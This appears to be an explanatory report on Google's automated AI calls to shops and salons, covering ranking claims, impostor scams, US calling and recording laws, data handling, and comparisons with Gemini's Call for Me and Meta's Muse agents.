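We can't conclude much from the roughly 19 jewellers who didn't respond in Blumenthal's test. They may have been busy or distrusted the number, or Google may have got stuck in their phone trees. His result may also be unusually bad, since Invoca found that businesses missed only 26% of service-price calls.

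### Does missing a call lower a shop's ranking?

Several marketing firms warn that missing the calls can make a business less visible on Google. Beyond Indigo Pets tells vets that if they keep missing them, Google will assume they are closed or unresponsive and stop showing them in its price results. It says this "might eventually also affect normal SEO", meaning their ranking in ordinary search results. Fisher goes further, saying that "being reachable is ranking", but neither source gives any data.

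Missing a call can hurt how a shop appears in one shopper's summary. If nobody at the optician's picks up, Google can't report that the shop has the clip-ons unless it has an inventory feed. In Digital Empathy's test, practices that answered appeared above those that Google couldn't reach. The order otherwise looked roughly alphabetical, so there was no obvious sign that Google was ranking them by quality.

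A lower ranking in ordinary search results would be far more serious for a shop, because it would affect searches by people who never asked for a call. Google has not said that missed calls lower a shop's ranking, and none of these firms has shown that they do.

Google's closest documentation on whether unanswered calls affect a shop's search results is about advertising. Google's *Manage leads and jobs* says that a business's ads may show how quickly it usually replies to messages, if it has had at least two message enquiries in the past 90 days. This shows that Google measures responsiveness to written messages for paid ads, but not that an unanswered phone affects unpaid results.

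A study of more than 350,000 business locations, cited by Retail Insider, found that AI search recommends only about 1.2% of local businesses. That may be a good reason to improve a Business Profile, but it doesn't measure what happens when a shop misses a call.

Comparing shops that answer with shops that don't wouldn't show whether answering affects a shop's ranking either. A well-staffed shop is more likely to pick up the phone, and it probably also has happier customers and more reviews. It could rank higher for those reasons even if Google ignored its phone record.

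A better test would start with a few hundred shops that often miss Google's calls. Researchers could choose half at random, give them an AI receptionist that answers only those calls, and track where all the shops rank for the same searches over several months. If the half with the receptionist rose and the others didn't, the consultants would have evidence that answering the calls improves a shop's ranking. An agency with many clients could run this test.

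Localogy speculated that Google could one day direct more calls to businesses that pay, and Digital Empathy speculated that ads might appear as part of the process.

### When a machine answers

Another company's AI now answers some of Google's calls, as in Fisher's plumbing example. The Daily Groomer says this sometimes happens at salons that use Teddy, where the two programs discuss shampoo and prices.

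Google once sold a simple version of such a receptionist, called CallJoy, from its in-house incubator. It cost $39 a month, blocked spam calls and told callers the opening hours. Search Engine Land's *The Google Assistant may start calling businesses to confirm in-stock inventory* raised the possibility that Google's automated caller would one day phone a shop that used CallJoy. The article also noted that many small shops don't answer the phone, which was part of why Google sold CallJoy.

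An AI receptionist can save a shop money if it can answer callers' questions. At 67 cents of staff time per call, a service costing $39 a month would pay for itself at about 59 calls a month, or two a day, including calls from ordinary customers. Current services may cost more, and someone still has to set them up and correct their mistakes.

An AI receptionist at a groomer's can answer almost as well as a person, because the prices and open appointments are in the computer. At a shop that sells goods, the AI receptionist can't look at the shelf, so it will repeat any mistake in the stock records, just as an inventory feed would. If it can't get a person to check, the shop would do better to send Google its stock records, which would make the call unnecessary.

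To test whether the software will help an anonymous caller, an owner can phone the shop, refuse to give a name, and ask whether a product is in stock.

### Callers who only claim to be from Google

Fraudsters pretended to be from Google long before its automated calls to stores began. The Daily Groomer found more than one call about "urgent Google listing verification" in a batch of salon calls, and classed them as spam. Google's genuine calls make this fraud easier, because an employee who has learned to cooperate with a robotic voice from Google may also cooperate with an impostor.

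Google says its automated calls come from a set of designated numbers, but it doesn't list them in its advice to businesses. A list would offer limited protection anyway, because callers can fake the number a shop sees. A call from a person can also be real, since Google's operators make some calls themselves. They may also phone about a business's Google Ads account, but Google says they won't ask for payment details over the phone or promise a special place in its results.

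A shop can safely tell any caller whether a toy is in stock and what it costs, because staff would tell anyone who walked in. Digital Empathy warns practices not to give out passwords, verification codes, payment information or access to their Business Profile. A fraudster with a verification code could take over the shop's listing and change its phone number. Staff should also be careful if a caller asks an ordinary stock question and then asks about the shop's account.

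For written messages, Google tells businesses to look for a blue tick beside the sender's name. On WhatsApp, the verified account is called "Google Maps", sometimes followed by the country's name.

If a call seems fake, Google advises hanging up without pressing any buttons, even if the voice says a button will stop the calls, because pressing it may lead to more. Businesses in the US can report the call to the Federal Trade Commission, and Google has a form for reporting callers who use its name. An employee who mistakenly hangs up on a genuine store call probably loses the shop one possible sale, which is much less harmful than losing control of its listing.

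## Which laws apply to the calls and their recordings?

The laws that matter most for store calls are calling laws, which limit who may phone people with an artificial voice, and recording laws, which limit who may keep the audio. Google can probably phone most shops' landlines legally in the states where it offers the calls. Its legal position is weaker when a shop's public number is a mobile number, because federal law requires consent for artificial-voice calls to mobile phones.

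### Five missing states

Google excludes Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska from its automated calls and gives no reason on its help page for businesses. The exclusion also covers calls to book appointments and ask about restaurant waiting times, so the reason can't be specific to stock checks.

When Google released Duplex more widely in March 2019, it left out seven states. *Google's AI Assistant Wants to Make Restaurant Reservations For You* (Newcomb, 2019) reports the omissions and includes a statement from Google about respecting local and state laws. Google soon added most of these states, according to 9to5Google, and by April 2021 only Louisiana was still excluded. The Verge's *Google's AI reservation service Duplex is now available in 49 states* reports that Google cited unspecified local laws there and had no date for adding the state. Google had also added a call-back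 number to Duplex for legal reasons.

| Date | States without Google's automated booking calls |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska, Texas |
| May 2019 | Kentucky, Louisiana |
| April 2021 | Louisiana |
| July 2025 | Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska |
| April 2026 | Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska |

The July 2025 list comes from PYMNTS's coverage of the launch of service-price calls. So Google once offered booking calls in four of the five states and later withdrew them. Google hasn't said whether it decided that it had misread their laws in 2019 or whether something about the calls or the risk had changed.

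### Indiana and Minnesota require consent first

The Indiana and Minnesota statutes are nearly identical. Each covers a device that selects and dials phone numbers and delivers a "prerecorded or synthesized voice message". The caller must either have the subscriber's consent beforehand or use a live operator who gets it before the message begins. Google's agent discloses that it is automated only after it has started talking.

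Google could argue that a conversation isn't a "message", but that would be hard in Minnesota, where the statute defines a message as "any call, regardless of its content". The Minnesota Attorney General's Office attached this definition to a 2024 memo, *Minnesota's Automatic Dialing-Announcing Device Law*. The argument is stronger in Indiana because Indiana Code's *Regulation of Automatic Dialing Machines* (2016) has no such definition.

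Both laws define "subscriber" to include people living with the person who pays for the line, so Google could also argue that they protect only homes. But Indiana separately bans automated calls to hospitals, police and fire departments, which would be odd if its law covered only homes. Minnesota Statutes' *Definitions* (2025) uses "residential subscriber" when defining sales calls, which suggests that "subscriber" alone includes shops.

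In 2017, a federal appeals court upheld Indiana's law against a challenge by a veterans' group that claimed a right to make automated political calls. In *Patriotic Veterans, Inc. v. Zoeller*, which FindLaw reproduces, Judge Easterbrook wrote that Indiana could require advance consent for any automated call, whatever its subject. He reasoned that calls with no live person behind them are cheap to make and frustrating to receive, so without legal limits there would be a great many. His reasoning fits Google's calls to stores fairly well, but the case was about recordings, and the court didn't consider software that can listen and reply.

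Both states exempt calls to people who have a current business relationship with the caller. An optician who verified her Business Profile and buys ads from Google might qualify, but one who never claimed her profile probably wouldn't. Google could therefore offer store calls in both states by phoning only shops that had signed up for them, though shoppers would hear from fewer shops, at least at first.

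The penalties are serious enough to make a company cautious. In Indiana, a violation is a misdemeanour, the attorney general can sue, and anyone can ask a local court to stop the calls. Counsel Stack's *Restrictions on use of automatic dialing-announcing device* (2026) shows the consent rule still in force with the same wording. In Minnesota, people who receive unlawful calls can sue for damages, and the state can seek up to $50,000 in civil penalties.

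Minnesota's legislature amended the section on penalties in 2023, during the period when Google withdrew its calls. The amendment could have influenced Google's decision in Minnesota, but it wouldn't explain the withdrawal from other states. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office describes a fairly mild enforcement policy. It contacts the caller after one verified complaint, and after at least three it may ask the caller to sign a promise to stop. It may sue a caller who doesn't sign promptly. Each complainant has to swear an affidavit, which takes a shopkeeper much more effort than a two-minute call.

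### Louisiana, Montana and Nebraska refer to recordings

The laws in the other three states date from the early 1990s and cover "recorded" messages but don't mention synthesized ones. Google's agent generates its replies during the call, so Google has a reasonable argument that these laws don't apply. But if the agent plays the same stored introduction on every call, a court could easily treat that part as a recording.

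If the laws do apply, Google isn't exempt just because it isn't selling anything. Louisiana and Montana both restrict automated calls for "soliciting information", which fairly describes a call asking an optician about clip-on sunglasses.

Louisiana has the most awkward conditions. FindLaw's *Prohibited practices* (2023) reproduces them:

- The caller needs consent.
- Calls may take place only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., Monday to Saturday, and not on state holidays.
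- The equipment may not operate unattended.
- The message must give the caller's name and phone number within 25 seconds, and again at the end.
- During business hours, a person must promptly answer that number and be able to explain the calls.

Google could meet some of these requirements fairly easily. Louisiana Revised Statutes' *Agreement of consent to receive calls* (1991) lets the equipment itself ask for consent, so the agent could say "May I continue?" and wait for a yes. That consent would cover only that call. The ban on unattended equipment is harder to meet, because paying someone to watch each call would remove much of the benefit of automating it. This may be why Google had still not added Louisiana in 2021. As in Indiana and Minnesota, an existing business relationship would help, because Louisiana Revised Statutes' *Exceptions to use* (1991) includes an exception for it.

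Montana's law carries a fine of up to $2,500 and has an exception for "responding to an inquiry initiated by any person", according to FindLaw's *Unlawful automated telephone solicitation* (2024). The exception more naturally covers automated calls to the person who made the inquiry, whereas Google calls the store. Google could still argue that it is responding to the shopper's inquiry, and the wording just about allows that reading.

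In Nebraska, a company doesn't need consent for automated calls that aren't sales calls, but it must register the device, submit a detailed explanation of its planned use, and have the text of the current message on file. Registration is free. The Nebraska Public Service Commission's *Autodialer Information* says the registration requirement applies to every autodialer calling into the state, whatever the message and wherever the call comes from.

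Google has no complete text to file with the commission, because its agent writes a different question for each product and then responds to whatever the shop says. A school district, by contrast, can easily file a message that says it is closed for snow. Google could offer a template, but the commission might not accept it.

The commission's *Automatic Dialing-Announcing Devices Rules and Regulations* (2018) also bars companies from making these calls before 1 p.m. on a Sunday, when many shops are already open. It limits the message to two minutes, not counting the time the other person spends responding, so an optician could take five minutes to check the rack without putting Google over the limit.

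### How well these laws explain the list

The consent rules explain well why Google doesn't call stores in Indiana and Minnesota, and Louisiana's ban on unattended equipment is a plausible reason not to call there. The lack of calls in Montana and Nebraska is harder to explain. A cautious lawyer might advise against calling in those two states, but Google could argue that its agent doesn't play recorded messages.

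Google offers store calls in California, although the state's Public Utilities Code generally requires a natural voice to introduce an automated call before a device plays a prerecorded message. If Google thinks its agent doesn't play a "prerecorded message" under California law, it could make the same argument about "recorded message" in Montana, which it excludes, so the wording of the statutes alone doesn't explain the difference. The reason may be commercial, though this is a guess. About 6% of Americans live in the five excluded states and nearly 12% live in California, so Google gives up much less by excluding those five than it would by excluding California.

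### Federal law protects mobiles more than shops

The main federal law is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. It restricts calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to mobile phones, homes, emergency lines and hospital patients' rooms. Outside emergencies, callers generally need the recipient's "prior express consent". The restriction doesn't cover ordinary business landlines, so a store with one can't use it to stop Google's calls.

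The Act also restricts automatic dialling equipment, as ALFA International's *Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA)* explains. Google probably avoids that restriction because the Supreme Court limited it in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, and Google picks shops that may have the product. But the rule on artificial voices applies regardless of how the caller chose the number.

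In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A few weeks earlier, New Hampshire voters had received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The ruling also covers AI voices that don't imitate a real person. Callers may still use AI voices, but the ruling confirmed that they need the same consent as anyone who plays a recording.

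The ruling may now carry less weight in court, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that the FCC's reading of the Act doesn't bind federal trial judges in private lawsuits. A judge could decide independently whether Google's agent has an artificial voice, though it is hard to see how a judge could find that it doesn't, since a computer produces the voice.

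In August 2024, the FCC proposed further rules on AI-generated calls. When asking for consent, callers would have to say that it covers such calls, and they would have to disclose at the start of each call that it uses AI. The disclosure rule would change little for Google, whose agents already say that they are automated. The consent rule would be a bigger problem, because Google doesn't ask shops for consent in advance.

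Under FCC rules, a company needs written consent to advertise to mobile phones with an artificial voice. For an informational call, spoken consent is enough, and giving the caller a phone number may be too. Google's calls to stores look informational, because Google asks a question and doesn't try to sell the shop anything. Google tells businesses that sharing their details can bring in customers, but that is not a sales pitch for a Google product.

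### The shop with only a mobile phone

Federal law protects any number assigned to a mobile service, even if its owner uses it for business. If an optician who works alone displays her mobile number on the shop window, Google needs her consent before calling it to ask about clip-ons.

Google can make a decent case that it has permission to call. In 1992, the FCC said that people who knowingly release their phone numbers have in effect given permission to be called, unless they say otherwise. In *Help protect against fraudulent calls*, Google says it makes automated calls only to businesses with public numbers meant for calls from the general public, and that businesses can opt out during the call. The question is also an ordinary one that the optician would have been glad to answer if the traveller had phoned about clip-ons.

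The Act requires consent to a call with an artificial voice, and a shop owner doesn't obviously give it by putting her number in the window. She put it there for customers, who have to spend their own time calling her, whereas Google's software can phone 20 shops for one shopper without the shopper waiting on the line. Her right to opt out doesn't solve this, because it comes after the phone has rung and the Act requires consent before the call. She may not even have given Google her number, since Google lists many businesses that have never claimed their profiles.

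The objection is strongest for those unclaimed profiles. Google has a better case if the owner has verified her profile, entered the mobile number herself and left calls about customers' enquiries switched on. Google would be much safer if these calls were off by default and she had to switch them on, because she could then hardly claim that she hadn't agreed.

Google might also argue that the shopper makes the call and Google only supplies the tool. In a 2015 ruling on apps that sent text messages, the FCC considered a similar argument and looked at whether the user chose to send the message, who would receive it and when it would be sent. A shopper decides to ask about sunglasses, but Google chooses the shops and the time, so Google looks more like the caller.

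People who receive unlawful calls can claim $500 per call, and a court can raise this to as much as $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. Across many calls, these sums can grow large enough to attract class actions. In a hypothetical case where Google made a million store calls and one in ten went to a mobile without valid consent, the basic claims would total $50 million.

Google could reduce the risk by not calling mobiles, but it would have to identify them first. In the Indiana case, the court noted that people can move a landline number to a mobile, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Companies sell lists of transferred numbers, but Google hasn't said whether it uses one. Skipping mobiles would also exclude many of the smallest shops, which often send Google no stock data.

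The rule can produce strange results. If the optician has a landline that forwards calls to her mobile, Google's call to the landline is probably lawful because that number isn't assigned to a mobile service, even though the call rings the same phone as one made directly to her mobile number.

No known court ruling or enforcement action deals directly with Google's store calls. A lawsuit over a call to a mobile number seems most likely to produce one, since Google doesn't make these calls in the states with the clearest bans.

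### What saying "this call is recorded" achieves

Federal law and the laws of most states let one party to a call record it without telling the other. Google runs the agent that takes part in the conversation, so Google can count as a party and record, for example, an optician in New York without asking her.

About a dozen states require everyone on a call to consent to its being recorded. *Google Duplex Won't Be Available in These 12 States at Launch* (2018) lists them, including California, Florida, Illinois and Montana, and reports that a Google employee expected Duplex to skip all 12. But in March 2019, Google offered Duplex in all of them except Montana, which is also the only one of the 12 on today's list of excluded states. Recording laws therefore can't be the main reason for the exclusions.

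Google avoids this problem by announcing the recording at the start of the call. An employee who hears this and keeps talking has in effect agreed to be recorded. The California Supreme Court took this view in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a case about a brokerage that recorded calls with its California clients from Georgia. The court applied California's stricter law to the calls, but said that a business doesn't break that law if it warns people at the outset. Montana's law also makes an exception when people have been warned. Because Google makes the announcement everywhere, it doesn't need to work out which state's law applies to each call.

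The announcement works less well if the person who heard it passes the phone to someone else. For example, a cashier in Los Angeles might answer and then hand the phone to the optician, who doesn't know the call is being recorded. To be safe, Google's agent should repeat the announcement when a new person comes on the line. The phone may also pick up customers talking at the counter, who at a pharmacy could be discussing a prescription.

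Agreeing to be recorded doesn't cover agreeing to receive the call. An optician called on her mobile may let Google record her and still have a claim that it shouldn't have phoned. People who object to the recording have fewer options than in 2018, when Duplex offered to call a reporter back on an unrecorded line. Google doesn't mention this option in its current advice to businesses, and hanging up seems to be the main alternative.

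### Does the agent have to identify itself?

FCC rules require callers who use an artificial voice to state at the beginning who is responsible for the call, and to give a phone number during or after the message. "This is an automated service from Google" meets the first requirement. The rules don't currently require callers to say that the voice comes from AI.

State laws on AI disclosure mostly deal with other situations. California's 2019 law on bots bans the use of a bot that hides what it is in order to encourage a sale, but it covers bots that communicate online, not over the phone. Utah's law on generative AI protects consumers who deal with businesses, whereas here the call goes to a business on a consumer's behalf.

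California added a rule for phone calls in 2025. When an automatic device plays a prerecorded message in an artificial voice, the natural-voice introduction must disclose that the voice is artificial. Whether the rule covers Google's calls to stores depends on whether its agent plays a "prerecorded message," a question that also arises in Montana. If it does, the larger problem for Google in California is that no human introduces the agent, so the calls lack the entire introduction, not only the disclosure.

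More AI laws are coming, but few seem aimed at calls like these. According to Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), recent state laws mainly cover automated decisions, companion chatbots, deepfakes and professional services that use AI. Nebraska, one of the excluded states, has passed a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, which WashU Law's *All AI Regulations by Jurisdiction* lists with a date of July 2027.

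### What happens to the data

To request a store call, a shopper gives Google the product details, a location, and an email address or phone number for the reply. For service-price calls, Google says it may share everything on the form with the businesses it contacts, including the customer's name, but the agent in the plumbing call said it had no name to give. Google hasn't published an equivalent statement for store calls.

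A shop would rarely need the shopper's name to check its stock, and sometimes the shopper would prefer to leave it out. Google's examples for store calls include health products, and someone in a small town who wants a pregnancy test may not want three local pharmacies to know who is asking. If Google doesn't need the name, the simplest protection is not to pass it on.

Google says it records the calls for quality assurance and to improve its services. These purposes could include training the software that makes the calls, but Google doesn't say so explicitly.

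People may see some of the data too. On its help page for service-price calls, Google says that trained reviewers help improve the AI models behind Search, and that it disconnects what they see from users' accounts and uses automated tools to remove identifying details. These precautions suit a shopper's typed request better than they protect the employee who answered the phone. She may have no Google account involved, and her voice can identify her even if the software deletes her name. Google doesn't say whether this description covers recordings of calls or only what people type into Search.

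Google's help pages about the calls give no retention period for the recordings. Stock information goes out of date within days, so Google can't need the audio for long to serve the shopper. It has more reason to keep recordings to handle complaints or improve its software. A shop would have to ask Google whether it still has a particular recording.

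## How do the store calls differ from those made by Gemini and Meta's Muse?

In AI Mode, Google chooses several shops, calls them all about the same product and then tells the shopper what they said. Two newer calling services are more like personal assistants. Call for Me, a feature of Google's Gemini assistant, phones one business and can make a booking or change an order while the user follows the conversation. Meta's AI agent, Muse, also makes bookings and deals with customer service lines, but it reports to the user after the call.

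### Google's calls for appointments

In May 2026, Google announced calls to home repair, beauty and pet care businesses. It had already called plumbers, hair salons and groomers in 2025 to ask about service prices, so many of these businesses had probably received a call from Google before.

In November, Google brought calls for these three trades and car repair to Ask Maps, the part of Google Maps where users ask Gemini questions. Someone can type "Find me a 4 p.m. nail appointment near me" and get a list of open slots at nearby salons, according to Newsroom America's *Google Maps Adds AI Trip Itineraries and Appointment Booking for the Holidays* (2026). Ask Maps also looks for appointments online, so it may not call a salon that posts its open times there.

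Accounts differ on whether Ask Maps also books the appointment by phone. According to the headline *Google Maps' chatbot can find appointments and call to book them* (Holt, 2026), it does. *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking* (Steele, 2026) also describes the feature as a way to schedule appointments. Google's one-line summary at the top of *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* (Khorasani, 2026) mentions only that users can "find local appointments".

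For a request like the nail appointment, Google seems more likely to look for open times than to book one. If it called three salons that were free at four o'clock and booked each one, the user would have three appointments, and two salons would lose an hour's work. It makes more sense to collect the times and let the user pick one. Google could then call again to book it, as it already does for some appointments when customers ask.

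Google began releasing the Ask Maps update for Android phones and iPhones on 16 November. Ask Maps is available in more than 200 countries and territories, but appointment finding started only in the US.

### Call for Me

Google began testing Call for Me on its Pixel 11 phones on 24 September 2026. *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (Oberoi, 2026) gives the example of someone who has ordered one pizza and wants a second. They tell Gemini, which phones the restaurant and changes the order. Google's own examples include reserving a patio seat, rescheduling an appointment and asking a hardware store whether it has an item. The hardware store call serves the same purpose as an AI Mode store call, except that the user chooses which store to phone.

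Call for Me builds on two older Pixel tools. Direct My Call shows phone menu options on the screen, and Hold for Me alerts the user when a person comes back on the line. With both, the user still had to place the call and do the talking. With Call for Me, Gemini does that too. When someone answers, it introduces itself as an AI assistant and says whom it is calling for. The user can read a live transcript and take over at any point.

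Call for Me calls from the user's own phone number, according to *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026). An optician therefore sees what looks like an ordinary customer's number, which may make her more likely to pick up, and she can call the user back if she finds the clip-ons later. It isn't clear whether Call for Me skips shops that have opted out of Google's automated calls. Google also has a better argument that the user is legally the caller than it does with store calls, because the user chooses both the business and when to call.

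Chen (2026) reports in *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* that Gemini can't complete a payment or share health information on these calls, so the user has to step in for either. For example, if a restaurant asks for a card number to hold a table, the user has to take over and read it out.

Few people can use Call for Me so far. At launch, users needed a Pixel 11, the test version of Google's phone app and a paid Gemini plan. 石井 (2026), in *AI電話発信代行！Pixel 11「Call for me」ベータ展開【米国】*, lists the eligible plans as Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra, and says users must be in the US with their phones set to English. Keverenge reports that Google extended the feature to Pixel 10 phones in November.

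The names are easy to mix up. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* uses "Call for me" for both the Pixel feature and a 2025 Google test that was called "Ask for Me". It also counts the Pixel feature as Google's second attempt at such calls, but the feature is at least the fourth if Duplex's restaurant bookings are included. The article is right about the main difference, which is that users of the earlier services couldn't follow or join a call.

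### Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse in early September 2026 as a personal agent that sends emails, shops and books travel. Its employees had been testing phone calls since August, and Meta began giving the feature to users within days of the launch. Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, reported for Reuters that Muse could book haircuts, check whether a store had an item and get quotes from different contractors. Muse therefore handles the same tasks as store calls and service-price calls, and many of those that Call for Me handles.

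One Meta employee had Muse phone his insurance company and wrote that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI". But Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quotes Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, whose customer service call got through a phone tree and a wait on hold and solved the problem.

In mid-September, Meta tried to get past the hang-ups by turning on "human agent calls" for half of its employees. Muse could then pass a request to a trained contractor, who phoned the business. Employees who didn't want this had to join an opt-out group. Google had also used human operators for Duplex, but booking a restaurant table takes little more than a name and a time, while a call to an insurer may require a policy number and a date of birth.

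The internal posts that Koebler and Paul saw show that many employees disliked the idea. One tester learned only after the call that a person had made it, and worried about what they had shared thinking only software would see it. When Meta pointed to the contractors' training, an employee replied that training isn't a security mechanism. Another employee, who had asked for help negotiating his internet and cable bill, found from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference during the call.

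A Meta vice president replied that "it was a miss" to start the test without proper disclosures, and that the company had rolled it back for now. She promised that the contractor would not work on Meta projects again. TechSpot says the test ended partly because of "problems with some call center operators", but Paul's report documents only this one.

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Reuters that employees' reactions had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that Meta would release the human calls only when they were ready and came with proper disclosures. The leaked posts are less positive, but people who are content with a test have less reason to write about it or leak.

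The vice president also wrote that some tests indicated human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, from a "lower percentage" for the AI. She did not give the lower figure or define success. If it were 80%, human callers would cut the failures from 20 in every 100 calls to between two and five, which would help explain why Meta was willing to take the risk. Meta had also relied on people about a decade earlier, when it tested an assistant called M. Media reports later estimated that people did around 70% of M's tasks.

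Meta withdrew only the human callers. Muse kept making calls by AI, and on 12 November Meta opened them to all paying subscribers in the US. Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*, lists scheduling appointments, making reservations and waiting on hold among its uses. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, promoted it for "insurance? cable? DMV? dinner res?", in a post that Grace L. (2026), in *Meta Now Lets AI Handle Phone Calls for Paying Users*, reproduces. (The DMV is the state office that issues driving licences.)

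Muse's calls now require a subscription, which starts at $20 a month and has a weekly allowance of 500 million tokens, the units in which Meta measures use of the agent. Owen (2026), in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you*, summarizes a TechCrunch report that many businesses hang up on AI callers, so the September problem hadn't gone away. Owen adds that the report doesn't explain how calls count against the allowance. *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Wang told Axios at the launch that the free version would be enough for the "vast majority" of users.

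### Other agents that make calls

Keverenge lists three more AI services that can make phone calls. Grok Bot, an agent that shares its name with the chatbot Grok, can phone US businesses and individuals who have agreed to receive its calls. The startup Instinct offers calls through its Concierge service. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can make calls if the user connects it to an outside service such as AgentPhone.

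Requiring individuals to agree first is sensible, since most people answer personal calls on a mobile, and federal law requires consent for calls to mobiles that use artificial voices. Keverenge says Google is exploring having Gemini phone the user's friends and family, which would raise the same issue.

### The designs side by side

| | Store calls | Ask Maps | Call for Me | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
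| Who chooses the businesses | Google | Google, from those nearby | The user | The user can name one; unclear who picks when the user wants several quotes |
| What the agent can do | Ask about stock, price and offers | Find appointments; accounts differ on booking | Ask, book, change orders, wait on hold | Ask, book, handle customer service, wait on hold |
| Whether the user can follow the call | No | Not documented | Yes, by live transcript, and can take over | Gets a transcript and summary afterwards |
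| How it identifies itself | As an automated caller | Not documented | As an AI assistant calling for the user | Businesses learn that it is AI; exact wording not documented |
| If a call fails | Other shops may still answer | Other businesses may still answer | The user can step in | Meta tested human callers, then withdrew them |
| Who can use it | People in the US, except in five states; free | People in the US | US owners of a Pixel 10 or 11; paid Gemini plan at launch | Paying subscribers in the US, from $20 a month |

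A failed call matters least to someone using store calls, because Google phones several shops. Call for Me phones only one business, but the user is there to step in if the call goes wrong.

A failed call is harder to recover from with Muse than with the other two. A customer with a billing problem can't try a different insurer, and the descriptions of Muse's calls mention a transcript afterwards but no way for the user to join in. This makes Meta's interest in human callers easier to understand. Letting the user take over, as Google does, would fix some of the same failures without showing a stranger the user's details.

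Shops also have more reason than insurers to stay on the line. An optician who hangs up on a store call may lose a sale, but an insurer that hangs up on Muse loses nothing at first, because the customer has already paid. The insurer's staff may also have good reason to refuse, since they have to make sure that a caller is entitled to discuss a policy, and an AI's statement that it is calling for the policyholder doesn't prove that. Shops don't need any proof before they say what they have in stock. The hang-ups on Muse are therefore weak evidence about how shops treat Google's store calls, although any agent that discloses that it is automated gives people a reason to hang up.

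### Is it worth following a call?

A live transcript would help when a business asks something the agent can't answer, such as the width of the traveller's lenses. A traveller following the conversation through Call for Me could take over, measure them and answer.

However, if each call lasts four minutes, a shopper who watches calls to five opticians spends 20 minutes on them. Phoning all five would take just as long, so the shopper avoids only the talking. A store call takes perhaps two minutes of the shopper's time, to answer Google's questions and read the message. Supervision is much more worthwhile when most of the call is time on hold. In a 30-minute call to an airline with 25 minutes on hold, the user can do something else until a person answers.

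Whether a call is worth watching also depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the agent misunderstands something in a fraction *e* of calls, a watching user catches a share *s* of these mistakes, and each uncaught mistake costs *c*. Watching then saves an average of *e* × *s* × *c* per call. If *e* is 5% and *s* is one half, that is 2.5% of *c*. For a user who values their time at $20 an hour, watching a four-minute call costs $1.33.

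- A wrong answer about stock leads to a wasted trip of 40 minutes, worth about $13. Watching saves 33 cents, so it isn't worth the time.
- A birthday dinner for ten on the wrong Saturday costs $200 in lost deposits and a worse restaurant. Watching saves $5, so it is.

With these invented rates, watching a call is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than about $53. That fits how Google divides the calls, since those that ask questions run unattended and those that make bookings or place orders come with a live transcript.

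Mistakes in bookings and orders do more harm than mistakes in stock checks, partly because people discover them later. After a stock check, the shopper can still phone the optician before leaving and will see the clip-ons before paying. If Gemini asks for "another pizza" and the restaurant replaces the first one instead of adding a second, nobody may notice until someone opens the box. Mistakes can also hurt the business, since a restaurant that holds a patio table on Saturday for a diner who wanted Sunday may turn away other customers.

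People also watch less closely once they trust the software. A user whose last 20 calls went well may not read the transcript of the 21st. Meta's Muse raises a similar problem with written approvals. A separate system called Sentinel decides whether Muse may take an action online, may not, or must ask the user first, and Axios reports that Meta's executives worried about users approving requests by reflex if it asked too often. Requiring approval is harder on phone calls than on websites. Software can stop an agent before it presses a "buy" button, but on the phone the agent can commit the user by saying "yes, that works", and the person at the other end won't wait long while it asks for permission.

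Users of the Gemini app can reduce this supervision by including acceptable alternatives in their instructions. A diner who allows any time between six and eight has less reason to follow the call. But the diner may not think of every alternative, such as a table at the right time that is only at the bar or comes with a set menu at $90 a head.

Another advantage of unattended calls is that delays matter less. PhoneArena's *This new Google experiment uses AI to save you a phone call* noted that capacity limits could delay calls in the "Ask for Me" test. A shopper who expects a message within half an hour may not mind ten more minutes, but someone who plans to follow the call needs it to start while they are free.

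However, an agent that can only ask questions can't stop a popular toy from selling out before the shopper arrives, even if someone follows the call closely. Asking the shop to hold one would help. None of Google's examples for Call for Me includes this, though it would be much like reserving a table.

A stock question through Call for Me is probably worth more to a shop than a store call, because a shopper who asks Gemini to phone a particular optician has already chosen that shop and will quite likely come in if the item is in stock.

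Someone with the right phone and plan can already combine the two. The traveller could have Google ask the nearby opticians, read the summary, and then have Gemini phone the one that said it had the clip-ons, to check that they fit and ask the shop to hold them until five o'clock. The traveller would then have only one call to follow instead of five.
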